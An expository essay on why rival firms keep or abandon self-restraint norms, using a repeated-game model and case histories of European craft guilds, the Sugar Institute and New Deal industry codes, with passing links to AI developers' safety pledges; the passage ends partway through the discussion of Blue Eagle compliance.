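# How long industry self-restraint lasts under competition, from guilds to AI developers

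## What a restraint norm is and when rivals keep one

Competing firms sometimes agree to give up a profitable way of competing. Medieval craft guilds set rules for materials and workmanship, twentieth-century American trade associations wrote codes of fair dealing, and artificial intelligence (AI) developers have published pledges about safety testing. Some of these arrangements lasted for centuries, others for a few years. They share a difficulty that arises even in a market with only two firms.

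Suppose two firms make the same kind of machine, and both test each new model for safety before selling it. The test costs money and delays every launch, and no law requires it. A firm that quietly dropped it would reach the market sooner, spend less, and take customers from its rival. If both dropped it, neither would gain on the other, and both would be selling riskier machines to buyers who might eventually notice. So each firm would rather both test than neither, but would do even better, for a time, if it alone stopped. The question is how long both will keep testing.

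Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe AI companies as facing a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, yet each expects to gain by not cooperating. Cooperation of this kind still leaves room for most of the rivalry, since two developers can keep up an agreed level of safety work while racing each other on research.

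Both firms test a *restraint norm*, a shared rule by which rivals give up a profitable way of competing, such as using cheaper materials or skipping tests. *Defection* means breaking the norm while rivals still keep it. *Free riding* is broader. It means benefiting from others' restraint without bearing its cost, which a firm can do without ever having promised anything. Nash, writing about the environmental codes of US trade associations, points out that companies get many of an association's collective benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. A member can also become a free rider by resigning, and Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, notes that resigning also lets it escape the scheme's penalties.

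*Coverage* is the share of the market held by firms under the norm. In the example, it is 100 percent until a third manufacturer, which never agreed to test, enters the market. *Member turnover* means entry, exit, merger or change of ownership among the firms under the norm. Turnover matters because a new owner inherits a promise someone else made.

### Restraint on price, on safety and on conduct

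Much of the economic theory of such agreements concerns price and output. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition directorate, starts with two firms that make the same product at the same unit cost. Competition drives the price down to that cost and eliminates any extra profit, but if the firms keep the price higher, they share extra profit from every sale.

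Keeping an agreement on quality or safety usually costs a company money up front. Askell and colleagues write that careful AI development requires data curation, system testing, research into social effects, and sometimes technical work to make a system reliable. They warn that a company may never recoup this spending through higher sales or avoided lawsuits. The cost is highest where the first firm to market gains the most, though they concede that being first may bring little or no advantage in AI.

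The safety norm mostly protects a reputation that the firms share. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, argue that one company's error damages its competitors because outsiders judge the whole industry by it. They cite a finding by Jarrell and Peltzman that a drug recall by one manufacturer lowered the value of a portfolio of fifty rivals' shares by 1 percent. In their own data on the US chemical industry, the harm that accidents did to other firms grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up a program of self-regulation. This is decent evidence that restraint can earn a return, but the return goes to the whole industry, so a firm that pays for a test gets only part of the test's value. Avoiding regulation also benefits the whole industry, and it has value only while firms believe that regulation might come.

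A further weakness is that a trade association that wants to protect a reputation can work on public perception and leave the underlying problem alone, as King and Lenox observe of the chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch can't do the same, because they need the fish to recover.

Restraint on advertising or conduct can resemble either a price agreement or a safety norm. If advertising mostly moves customers from one seller to another, rivals who all give it up save money immediately, much as they would under a price agreement. If the purpose is to calm critics, firms benefit through their reputation, as they do from a safety norm. Such norms are also hard to specify. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether firms with a tacit understanding on prices would regard a Christmas promotion as a breach, and most rules of fair dealing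 are similarly unclear.

Evidence from price agreements applies only in part to safety norms. In both cases, a firm weighs what it gains by defecting now against what it loses later. The size of the loss differs, because a price agreement gives its members a direct and regular profit to protect. For that reason alone, one would expect safety norms to be more fragile. But price-fixers usually have to hide from the law, while a safety agreement can operate in public and call on *outside enforcement*, meaning a regulator, insurer, court, distributor or buyer that can punish a firm for breaking the norm. Antitrust law still limits how far an association can punish its own members, even for a safety code.

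The public's interest differs too. When a price agreement collapses, customers pay less. When a safety norm collapses, they get a riskier product.

### Three tests of survival

A norm's survival can mean that its text still stands, that its members still comply with it, or that it still covers most of the market. The same agreement can meet one of these tests and fail another in the same year.

Responsible Care, the program that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989, is a clear example. Every member had to adopt its codes, and the number of participating firms in King and Lenox's sample rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, so by the first test the norm was holding.

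King and Lenox found no evidence that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved faster than non-members. They compared the toxic emissions that factories reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for toxicity, plant size and line of business. In some estimates members improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude that membership had no benefit than that it did harm. Emissions are also a better measure of whether the program's codes achieved their purpose than of whether companies followed them to the letter. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how much, so a company could in principle comply with a program to save office paper.

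Coverage depended on the measure. The 160 participants were about one in nine of the roughly 1,500 firms in the sample, but they owned about a third of the facilities. The association's whole membership produced a majority of the industry's output by volume. Output is probably the better measure for a norm that limits physical harm, but even output may mislead when the norm protects a shared reputation, because a single accident at a small outside firm can hurt every firm in the industry.

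Rising coverage can also be a bad sign, because the worst performers may join a scheme for its reputation, a tendency called *adverse selection*. King and Lenox relate this to their finding that firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members.

### The basic condition

Economists model the choice between keeping and breaking such a norm as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same decision again and again. Suppose the two machine makers each earn 10 a period while both test. A firm that skips the test while its rival still runs it earns 16 for one period. The rival then drops the test too, and each earns 4 in every later period. The threat is a permanent return to unrestrained competition. Ivaldi and colleagues use the same device and credit it to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*.

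The firm has to compare money now with money later, and for this it needs a *discount factor*, written δ: the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 next period counts as 9 today, and one of 10 in the period after that counts as 8.1. The two courses are then worth:

- keeping the norm: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)
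- defecting: 16 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping is at least as good as defecting when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 16(1 − δ) + 4δ, which simplifies to 12δ ≥ 6, or

δ ≥ (16 − 10)/(16 − 4) = 0.5.

The numerator, 6, is what a firm gains in the period in which it defects. The denominator, 12, is the drop from its profit in that period to its profit under the ordinary competition that follows. The threshold rises if defecting brings a larger gain and falls if profits after a breakdown are lower. If both firms earned 0 after a breakdown instead of 4, a discount factor of 0.375 would be enough. Above the current threshold, at δ = 0.6, keeping the norm is worth 25 and defecting 22. Below it, at δ = 0.4, keeping the norm is worth about 16.7 and defecting about 18.7.

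Ivaldi and colleagues get the same threshold of one half for two firms that share the profit from a high price, and they convert it to an interest rate. A firm that faces no risk and can borrow freely at a rate R has a discount factor of 1/(1 + R), so a factor of 0.5 corresponds to interest of 100 percent per period. Hardly any established company faces a rate that high over a year. Taken literally, the condition suggests that restraint should be common and durable.

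### What the condition leaves out

One reason for doubt is that the condition makes the norm possible but does not guarantee it. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that theory identifies which outcomes can persist but does not predict which one firms will reach. Two patient manufacturers may both skip the test for ever because each expects the other to.

The threat also has to be believable. If a firm that goes on testing alone after its rival has stopped earns 2, it will prefer to drop the test and earn 4. The rival knows this, so the threat is believable. But if some customers pay extra for a tested machine and the lone tester earns 5, it will keep testing, and its rival can defect without setting off the collapse that was supposed to deter it. The most conscientious firm in an industry may therefore be a poor enforcer, unless it has some other way to punish.

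The model also assumes that each firm knows what the other did and meant to do. Askell and colleagues name several ways real companies depart from this. Companies can invest more or less in safety, so there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it. A company may also defect by mistake, because it did not foresee what a small safety budget would lead to. Under the strict threat in the example, one misjudged test would end the norm for good. Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness, which keeps an error or a misreading from starting a cycle of distrust. But a firm that expects to be forgiven has less reason to be careful.

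Hidden conduct makes this worse. A seller who loses customers may not know whether a rival has cheated or demand has dipped, and a skipped safety test can go unnoticed until something fails. In the model, a "period" is the time a rival needs to detect a breach and respond, so slow detection lengthens the period and lowers the discount factor.

The discount factor also changes over time. Dal Bó (2002), in *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations*, models it as varying with interest rates and finds that the prices and profits firms can sustain depend on its volatility as well as its level. A norm that was easy to sustain when interest rates were low may be barely sustainable a few years later, even with the same members and rule.

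Growth and entry are also missing, and they relate to the three pressures that such agreements have had to withstand: falling demand, member turnover and market shift. A firm that defects gives up less future profit when demand is falling, and more when demand is growing and the number of firms is fixed.

Member turnover affects restraint partly by bringing in newcomers. Ivaldi and colleagues add to their model a probability, μ, that an outsider enters for one period and competes the extra profit away whatever the existing firms do. The threshold discount factor becomes 1/(2 − μ). The same formula fits the machine makers if an entrant with untested machines pushes both of them down to 4 for that period. With an even chance of entry in each later period, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. A firm with a discount factor of 0.6, which used to keep the norm, now does better to break it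 because the chance of entry makes future restraint worth less.

A *market shift* is a change in technology, distribution, customers or substitutes that raises or lowers the norm's cost to its members. If a new sales channel raises the profit from a quick, untested launch from 16 to 22, the threshold becomes (22 − 10)/(22 − 4), again about 0.67. If instead the test becomes more expensive and firms that keep the norm earn 7 rather than 10, the threshold becomes (16 − 7)/(16 − 4), or 0.75.

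The prospect of new technology can also make restraint harder to sustain. When Ivaldi and colleagues suppose that an outside innovator may wipe out both incumbents, with probability ρ in each period, the firms act as if their discount factor were (1 − ρ)δ. At ρ = 0.2 the machine makers need a true discount factor of at least 0.625, and once ρ passes one half no degree of patience is enough. Askell and colleagues raise the possibility that fast enough progress in AI could make development resemble a game that companies play only once, in which a rival's threat to retaliate next time would have little effect.

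## Craft guilds, from the Middle Ages to their abolition

A craft guild met most of the conditions for restraint in the repeated game. Its members usually worked in the same town for life and often left the workshop to a son, so each had many years of future business to lose by cheating. The guild also had the legal power to keep out new competitors, which the two machine makers lacked.

Craftsmen formed guilds in much of Europe from about 1100. De Vries (2019), reviewing Sheilagh Ogilvie's *The European Guilds*, notes that guilds had operated in nearly all of urban Europe for some eight hundred years by the time the French revolutionaries began to abolish them. The members were masters, who owned the workshops and employed the other people in them. A guild was therefore an association of competing firms, more like a modern trade association than a trade union.

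### How a guild restrained its members

A guild's power came from a town council or ruler, who gave its members the exclusive legal right to practise their craft within a given area. Anyone else who wanted to practise it there had to join, so in law the guild covered everyone in the craft in that area. Modern trade associations usually cannot compel anyone to join.

Joining a guild was slow and expensive. In many crafts a boy served an apprenticeship, worked for wages as a journeyman, submitted a test piece and then paid to become a master. Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* puts the average entry fee at more than a year's income. Virtually all guilds excluded women and Jews, and some capped the number of masters. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) reports that in seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the clockmakers' guild allowed at most 72 masters.

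A master who joined a guild accepted limits on how hard he could compete. Many guilds allowed him only one workshop and a set number of apprentices and journeymen. He could not exceed an output quota, open outside set hours or advertise, and many guilds forbade innovations that might draw customers away from other masters. Much like a price agreement, these rules kept prices up for every master who obeyed them.

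Other rules regulated quality by specifying materials, methods and dimensions. A weaver took his finished cloth to the guild's inspectors, who attached a seal if it passed. He could not legally sell the cloth without the seal.

Guild officials fined members who broke the rules, and public courts added penalties. In 1669 a town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's average annual wage for employing a female servant to weave. Courts punished customers too. In 1662 a Bohemian lord's court fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild.

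This kind of punishment avoids a weakness in the two-firm model, where a firm can punish a defector only by giving up its own restraint. A guild could fine the defector while maintaining its restraint, and could even profit from the fine. Ogilvie (2004), in *Guilds, efficiency, and social capital*, reports that German weavers who sold to unlicensed traders paid a fine and lost their cloth, and that the guild and the state shared the proceeds.

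### What the rules achieved

The case for guilds starts from the problem of shared reputation, which the chemical industry also faced much later. A merchant at a distant fair could not easily judge the quality of a cloth. A weaver who used bad yarn gained at once, while the damage fell on everyone who sold under the town's name. In principle, a guild could stop him by inspecting cloth and using a common seal, and buyers who trusted the seal would buy more.

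Ogilvie names Gustafsson and Richardson among those who argue that guilds solved this problem efficiently. She describes Gustafsson's evidence as guild statutes and plays and poems of the time that complained about poor workmanship. He thought most of the statutes concerned quality and wrote of "exceedingly harsh sanctions" for violations.

Epstein (1998) puts more weight on skill than on inspection. In *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, he argues that guilds arose to provide transferable skills through apprenticeship, and that they prospered for more than 500 years because they sustained markets in specialised labour and helped new techniques spread.

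Ogilvie is the leading critic of both arguments. For *The European Guilds* (2019), she analysed 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies over nine centuries. She concluded that guilds mainly enriched their members, by excluding competitors and keeping prices high and wages low. Ogilvie describes her databases as all the observations she could collect up to October 2017, so they are not a random sample. Lawsuits and petitions probably leave more records than quiet compliance does, so her databases may overstate conflict.

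Her evidence includes the Paris grocers' guild, which in the sixteenth century charged a journeyman about nine years' wages to become a master. The fee shows that membership was valuable, but it could have been valuable because customers trusted the guild's seal. The black market is stronger evidence. Many customers, especially poor ones, risked prosecution to buy cheaper goods from producers outside the guild, so they evidently did not want the guild's standard.

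Buyers who cannot judge quality need to know what standard to expect, but that standard can be low. A guild that bans the cheap grade certainly protects makers of the expensive grade from competition, though it may also keep some buyers from being deceived.

The evidence on training mostly favours the guilds' critics. Wallis (2005), in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds in pre-industrial Europe*, accepts that masters and apprentices could cheat each other but finds little evidence that guilds policed this effectively. In the mid-eighteenth century the Paris goldsmiths admitted a quarter of their new masters through special privileges and a third as masters' children who had served no apprenticeship. But some guild apprenticeships probably taught useful skills, as Ogilvie concedes.

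Much of the quarrel is about one industry, worsted weaving in Württemberg in south-west Germany, which Ogilvie studied through guild accounts and court minutes. Epstein (2008), in *Craft guilds in the pre-modern economy*, objects that she wrongly treats it as typical of Europe and oversimplifies the position she attacks. He also argued that quality control was poor there because the industry was rural and dispersed. Ogilvie replies in *Rehabilitating the Guilds* (2008) that weavers headed 26 to 43 percent of households in the industry's communities and that guild officers lived among them. She also counts four major worsted industries where guild quality controls failed, and eight other cases where quality controls succeeded without guilds.

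Twelve cases are a small sample for a continent with thousands of guilds, and most of them concern a cloth that people could learn to weave in months. They are weaker evidence about goldsmiths or clockmakers, whose customers had more reason to worry about hidden defects.

### The worsted weavers of Württemberg

In the 1560s, country people in the Black Forest began to weave worsteds, a type of light woollen cloth, for export. Peasants, women and journeymen from other crafts took up the trade. Established woollen weavers then lobbied the government to reserve it for themselves, and in 1597 those in the district of Wildberg obtained a guild that covered the villages as well as the small town. From 1650, the weavers also had to sell all their cloth to an association of merchant-dyers in nearby Calw, at fixed prices and in fixed quantities.

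The quality rules were limited. Ogilvie found that only 19 percent of the articles in the 1589 charter for neighbouring Calw and 12 percent of those in the national charter of 1686 dealt with quality. These articles did little more than set standard dimensions. The usual penalty was 15 Kreuzer, which was the lowest fine the guild ever imposed and about two days' earnings for a weaver, and weavers never faced expulsion for bad cloth.

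Wildberg's guild accounts survive for 1598 to 1647 and for 1666 to 1760. Officials fined 632 offences of known type in those years, of which 357 concerned quality. The average quality fine was 0.36 Gulden, a little under three days' earnings, while the average for all other offences was 0.59 Gulden. Breaches of the production monopoly, such as weaving without a licence, drew an average fine of 0.75 Gulden.

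| Period | Offences fined | Of these, for quality | Masters' sons among new masters, town | Masters' sons among new masters, villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1598–1647 | 259 | 185 (71%) | 60% | 19% |
| 1666–1699 | 89 | 61 (69%) | 91% | 80% |
| 1700–1760 | 284 | 111 (39%) | 91% | 88% |

Between 1700 and 1709 the guild fined 56 quality offences, or five to six a year, while the surviving lists show an average of about 184 practising weavers. So few fines could mean that weavers mostly obeyed or that inspectors mostly ignored offences. Buyers' complaints suggest the latter. Merchants tried to set up their own inspections as early as 1642 because they thought the guild's were unreliable. In 1686 one travelled from Calw to measure the guild's sealing counter, which he suspected was too short, and merchants later gained the right to inspect the seal and the workshops periodically. They were still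 complaining in 1777. Buyers have a reason to criticize what they are buying, but the guild's own officers gave similar accounts.

One of Wildberg's cloth inspectors asked to resign in 1660 because the sealing went very badly and anyone who said so "incurs great enmity". Inspectors had to reject the work of friends, relatives and neighbours. To avoid this problem, the guild in the Thuringian worsted town of Gera hid the weaver's name from inspectors, though exporters were widely ignoring its seal by the later seventeenth century. Wildberg's masters also rotated the inspector's post every two years by seniority so that everyone got a turn at the sealing fees, which gave inspectors little reason to become good at the job.

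The fines were too small to make up for this. If inspectors had caught one bad cloth in ten, to use an illustrative rate, an average fine of under three days' earnings would have cost the weaver less than a third of a day's earnings per bad cloth on average. He could easily have gained that much by working faster.

The inspectors did refuse some cloth, but their motives are hard to determine. In 1661 they refused to seal the work of Jacob Zeyher, who had for years sold very cheap cloth in Offenburg. They called it terrible and said it injured the craft. He replied that "the people want it like that from him". Ogilvie allows that he may have been cheating his customers, but they kept buying his cloth.

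The guild's other restraints made quality worse. Weavers and merchants capped what spinners could earn per pound of yarn, so spinners worked fast and produced coarse, uneven thread. Price ceilings on raw wool had a similar effect, because dealers who could not charge more for good wool supplied bad wool. By giving up price competition, the members also removed most of the reward for competing on quality, since merchants had to take each weaver's quota at a single price and nobody earned more by weaving well.

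The guild did put effort into other matters. It held an assembly about every seven months, where officials asked each master in turn to report offences, and over 95 percent of members attended. In 1707–8 it paid a spy to look for illegal apprentices in the villages. Over the whole period, 27 percent of its spending went on lobbying, a yearly sum equal to what a master earned in 115 days.

Ogilvie argues that defenders of guilds are inconsistent, because they describe guilds as too weak to enforce harmful rules yet strong enough to enforce useful ones. The criticism is partly fair, but an association can enforce one rule well and another poorly. The Wildberg guild enforced its rules strongly against outsiders and those who helped them, but weakly against members who sold poor cloth.

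### Slumps, closed membership and rural cloth

Guilds responded differently to falling demand, depending on who could change the rules. When the wool trade of Tournai in the Low Countries stagnated, the town granted mastership without examination to all its worsted weavers, woollen weavers and fulling workers in 1582. Three years later it waived apprenticeship for immigrants, and the industry boomed. Mons rescued its wool textile industry in 1676 by suspending the training and entry requirements for newcomers. In Maubeuge, in French Flanders, weavers who prided themselves on careful guild regulation lost ground from the 1730s to rural rivals, whose customers cared more about cost than quality. By 1750 the Maubeuge industry and its quality rules were gone.

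The Wildberg accounts are harder to interpret. Officials fined 113 offences in the 1620s but only 31 in the 1630s, as the Thirty Years' War reached the region. War may have reduced the amount of cloth, the number of weavers or the attention of inspectors, and the totals cannot be used to tell which. The reason the merchants' association at Calw ended is clearer. It chose to dissolve in the late 1790s because the French wars had destroyed the export trade, and its exclusive right to sell was no longer worth keeping.

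Guild membership in Wildberg became harder for outsiders to obtain. New rules allowed masters to train only their own sons, unless they had none, and outsiders paid several times what a master's son paid to join. By the later seventeenth century, four in five new masters in the villages were masters' sons, up from one in five. This reduced the risk that newcomers would compete away the profits of restraint, which in the model lowers the discount factor members need to sustain it.

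The quality norm did not benefit from closed membership. Quality fines fell from about 3.7 a year before 1648 to 1.8 a year after 1665, and after 1700 they also fell as a share of all fines. In the 1750s officials fined 21 breaches of the production monopoly and 6 breaches of quality rules. The numbers are small, and a guild with better weavers would also impose fewer quality fines. But the merchants saw no improvement in quality, and inspectors are unlikely to be strict in a guild of intermarried families. Closed membership probably helped the weavers defend their monopoly but made it harder for them to discipline one another.

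Rural competition did the most damage to guilds in general. A town's authority often ended at its walls, and from about 1500 merchants in England and the Low Countries increasingly had cloth made in the countryside, where no guild set prices or limited workshops. In the model's terms, this market shift raised the gain from defecting. It also reduced coverage, since much of the new production came from people who had never joined a guild.

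Württemberg's weavers avoided that problem because their guild already included the villages, but they faced competition from other regions. The West Riding of Yorkshire built the most successful worsted industry in eighteenth-century Europe on cheap, low-quality cloth. No guild controlled its quality or price. Merchants checked each piece when they bought it, and in 1806 they told a parliamentary inquiry that they never relied on the official stamp, even for higher-quality woollens. Gera, where the guild's control was breaking down, made better worsteds than Württemberg.

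These comparisons show that buyers could inspect a product themselves, at least if it was one that a merchant could measure and feel. They do not prove that guilds caused Württemberg's poor performance, because the regions differed in many other ways. Ogilvie accepts that central Europe also suffered from wars, high taxes and powerful landlords.

Württemberg's guilds responded to the competition by lobbying. In 1709–10 the weavers joined their usual enemies, the Calw merchants, in opposing a workshop in Stuttgart that planned to make more advanced worsteds, and in 1775 the two groups blocked another in Nagold. Blocking local rivals could not stop customers abroad from buying Yorkshire cloth.

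### Where guilds faded and where governments abolished them

Guilds in England declined as the state lost interest in them. Only a quarter of those that existed in 1500 survived to 1600, according to Ogilvie. The crown became reluctant to charter guilds outside London, so guilds elsewhere depended on town authorities, which had no power over the surrounding country. Industry grew fastest in places such as Birmingham, Leeds and Manchester, where guilds were absent or powerless. Even in London, only 38 percent of a sample of 850 merchants in the late seventeenth century had joined one of the livery companies, as the city's guilds were called. Many of the old companies still existed and held dinners but had lost control of their trades.

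Guilds declined less evenly in the Low Countries. Leiden abolished its craft guilds, and villages around Hondschoote in Flanders developed a huge cloth industry largely outside guild control. But Dutch guilds recovered some influence after about 1670.

Rulers in France, Spain, Austria and the German states had stronger reasons to keep enforcing guild privileges. Guilds gave them taxes, loans and political support, and enforcement cost little in the short run. The Calw merchants, for example, lent heavily to the Württemberg state. In 1736 the state greatly extended their privileges, citing the money they had raised during a recent threat of French invasion. Ogilvie argues that guilds lasted because members earned more than they could have in open competition and passed part of those earnings to the rulers who kept competitors out.

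Epstein interprets the same survival differently. He argues that guilds disappeared because states abolished them by decree, not because they failed to adapt. The dates fit his account in much of Europe. France abolished its guilds in 1791 and forced the same reform on countries its armies occupied, while Württemberg's guilds survived until 1864. But a guild that lasted until the government abolished it may have been useful to its customers, or may have depended on that government to survive.

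Events after governments withdrew support help to separate the two explanations. After the French abolition, tens of thousands of men and women applied to practise trades that guilds had controlled. When the woollen weavers' guilds of Brno lost their power over entry and technology in the 1760s, the industry grew immediately. So the legal barriers had been keeping out people willing and able to do the work. This is strong evidence about entry but not about quality, since many of the newcomers may have made worse goods.

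England is the better test of Epstein's claim, because guilds there lost control of their crafts without any general decree. If members had restrained themselves mainly to protect their reputations, that restraint should have survived the loss of the crown's support more often than it did. Epstein maintains that Ogilvie underestimates what guilds contributed in England and the Low Countries, and some may well have kept providing training or contacts after they could no longer police a trade. But that would not show that they could still hold rivals to a common standard.

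The Wildberg guild never faced that test, because the Württemberg state kept worsted weaving under guild control until 1864, more than sixty years after the export trade collapsed.

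## Trade associations and fair-competition codes, 1920s to 1975

Unlike guild masters, American manufacturers in the 1920s could not force rivals to join their association or keep newcomers out of their trade. They relied instead on a theory, popular in business and government, that competitors who knew more about one another would compete less destructively.

The theory behind price-sharing associations started from excess capacity. A half-idle factory costs almost as much to own as a busy one, so its owner will cut prices to fill it as long as each sale covers materials and wages. If he cuts them secretly for favoured customers, his rivals hear rumours, suspect more discounts than there are, and offer their own. Arthur Jerome Eddy's book *The New Competition* (1912) encouraged firms to form "open price associations", whose members told one another what they charged. By 1921 there were 150.

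The legal position of trade associations was uncertain. In 1921 the Supreme Court outlawed an exchange in which hardwood lumber firms reported the price and buyer of every sale (Genesove and Mullin 1999, *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*). Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, who strongly promoted trade associations, had his department collect industry statistics in the associations' place. In 1925 the Court accepted an exchange among makers of maple flooring, whose association summarised members' figures and released them to the whole trade. By 1927 an association could probably circulate statistics and publish a code of ethics, but any firm that disliked the code could stay out.

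### The Sugar Institute, 1928 to 1936

American cane sugar refiners had far too many refineries in 1927. European beet production had recovered after the First World War, governments were subsidising it, and a fashion for slimness had reduced demand. In 1887 the industry had responded to a similar glut by merging into the Sugar Trust, but antitrust law now ruled that out. So in January 1928, fourteen of the fifteen refiners formed the Sugar Institute.

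The Institute's main rule was that a refiner must announce its prices and terms publicly and offer them to every customer alike. Members gave up secret rebates and quantity discounts, so a chain like Kroger would pay the same price as a corner grocer. Other rules banned disguised discounts, such as free storage in a warehouse that the customer partly owned. The Institute never fixed prices or market shares, and a refiner could still cut its price openly. This kind of rule suited sugar because, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Sugar Institute, Inc. v. United States* (1936), refined cane sugar was a standardised product, and manufacturers who bought it cared about price, not brand. Members therefore did not have to judge quality, a task that had made enemies for Wildberg's cloth inspectors.

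Much of what historians know about the Institute's inner workings comes from notes that Louis Place, vice president of the McCahan refinery, took at its meetings from January 1929 to July 1930. He wrote them for about six colleagues, so he had little reason to be discreet, though he held strong views on how the Institute should operate.

Each refiner reported its production and deliveries every week, and the Institute's staff circulated the totals, which helped members detect cheating. A refiner whose sales had fallen could check whether the whole market had shrunk or whether its own share had dropped, which might mean that someone was offering secret discounts. In 1931 Place used the figures to show that McCahan's stocks had risen over the year but had shrunk as a proportion of the industry's, which suggested that it was not losing business to secret discounts. The Institute also hired private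 investigators to look into brokers and warehouses, and auditors to check the sugar that refiners kept in distant markets.

The thirty-day contract shows how members dealt with a suspected breach. When a refiner announced a price rise, customers could still buy at the old price until the next day and take delivery over the following weeks. A refiner that let a favoured customer delay delivery for longer was in effect giving that customer a discount. The Institute therefore limited contracts to thirty days and circulated separate figures for each refiner's undelivered orders.

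In January 1930 the representative of National, the second-largest refiner, complained that others were misreporting these figures. At the next meeting American Sugar and Spreckels admitted that they had large undelivered orders from the A&P grocery chain. A&P had sent them "dummy" delivery instructions, which it meant to cancel later, and they had reported the orders as settled. National, which had refused similar instructions, threatened to withhold its own figures and stop forcing customers to take delivery. A week later it agreed to resume reporting if everyone reported honestly. Genesove and Mullin found no other case of deliberate misreporting.

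The Institute's attempt to share sales figures failed. American Sugar, with a quarter of the market, refused from the start, and its president said its bookings were nobody else's business. Three other refiners then stopped reporting. The Institute responded by sending sales totals only to firms that supplied their own figures. This worked for a while, but the large refiners could already infer much about the market from their own sales, and each departure made the remaining totals less useful. By May 1930 only four southern refiners were still reporting, and the Institute gave up.

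The refiners did not abandon their arrangement after the breach over A&P, as the repeated game from the first section would suggest, where the threatened punishment is a permanent return to unrestrained competition. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) summarises a 2001 study of the Institute by Genesove and Mullin, which found that members forgave defections, punished them inconsistently and often adjusted the rules. When they did retaliate, they usually matched the breach on a small scale or renegotiated. Colonial, a small refiner that admitted some violations in October 1929, was still taking part in the Institute's deliberations the following March.

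Members could forgive one another partly because they could talk. A refiner could learn at a meeting whether a rival had cheated, misunderstood a rule or found a loophole, which the board could then close. In May 1929, for example, the board extended a ban on storing sugar in customers' warehouses to any warehouse in which a customer or broker had an interest. Members also had few ways to punish each other severely. Expulsion took a two-thirds vote of the directors present and would have released the offender from the code. The Institute more often blacklisted brokers and warehouses that broke its rules, so, like the Wildberg guild, it was harder on outsiders than on its own members.

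Despite these weaknesses, the Institute raised sugar prices. Within a year it had doubled refiners' margins, as measured by the Lerner index (the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of the price).

The Sugar Institute included every American cane refiner from September 1929, when the last holdout, California & Hawaiian, joined after failing to bring the cane and beet producers into one association. But the refiners' share of the country's sugar supply fell from more than 80 percent before the Institute existed to 70 to 80 percent afterwards, according to the federal District Court in New York in *United States v. Sugar Institute* (1934). Beet producers, most of whom belonged to a separate trade association, and Caribbean refiners remained outside the Institute, so they could benefit from a higher price for refined sugar without following its code. The Institute may therefore have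 caused part of the decline, although tariffs also affected who could sell in the United States.

The Department of Justice sued in March 1931, and the Institute lost in the District Court in 1934 and in the Supreme Court in March 1936. The Supreme Court accepted that competitors may cooperate by reasonable means against injurious practices, even legal ones, but it ruled against the Institute's main restraints. Members considered forming a reformed association but abandoned the idea in November 1936. The code had lasted eight years, and members largely kept to its reporting rules, at least during the period covered by Place's notes. Information sharing ended with the Institute, because the trade press, which could have continued it, went back to publishing estimates.

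### The Recovery Act codes, 1933 to 1935

In August 1933 the refiners proposed a stronger code under a New Deal farm law, evidently because they thought the Institute had too few penalties. Under their draft, violators could lose their government licences and owe damages for breach of contract, and the board could order audits at any time. The Secretary of Agriculture rejected the draft because it did too little for consumers, but other industries were getting much of what the refiners had asked for.

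Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act on 16 June 1933, at the bottom of the Depression. According to Phenomenal World's *The First New Deal* (2024), the act was meant to contain destructive competition and sales below cost. Kirat and Marty trace the idea to Gerald Swope, the president of General Electric, who wanted trade associations to be immune from antitrust suits and their rules to bind every firm in an industry. President Hoover had refused because he did not want compulsory associations, though he had promoted voluntary ones in the 1920s.

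Each industry drafted its own code, officials at the new National Recovery Administration reviewed it, and President Roosevelt signed it into law. The officials received more than 700 applications in the first six weeks and could not review every clause, so the earliest codes came closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written. There were 765 codes in all, including supplementary ones.

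More than 400 of them required firms to file their prices and give notice of any change, as the Sugar Institute had done. The fishing tackle code banned sales below "reasonable cost", the steel code banned new furnaces, and the ice code barred firms from luring away competitors' employees. In return for these restraints on competition, every industry had to raise wages. Many business leaders and officials believed that better-paid workers would buy more and so revive production. Average pay rose from 35 cents an hour in June 1933 to 43 cents in June 1934.

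A firm that broke its code risked six months in prison or a fine of up to $500, equal to 1,250 hours of wages at 40 cents an hour. Each day of violation counted as a new offence. But the administration relied mainly on a badge, the Blue Eagle, which firms that complied could display in their windows and on their products. The government urged consumers to boycott firms without one. Two million people turned out for a Blue Eagle parade in New York in September 1933. When Henry Ford refused to sign the car industry's code, newspapers attacked him and the governments of Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Maine stopped buying his cars.

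Taylor and Klein set out the choice facing a firm in these circumstances as a comparison of expected costs. In the simplest version, a firm complies if

pB + qF ≥ G + c.

B is the business the firm would lose without the Blue Eagle badge, and p is the firm's estimate of the chance of losing the badge. F is the loss from a fine or prison sentence, and q is the chance of that punishment. On the other side, G is the extra profit from defecting, and c is what the firm saves, mostly on wages, by no longer obeying the code.

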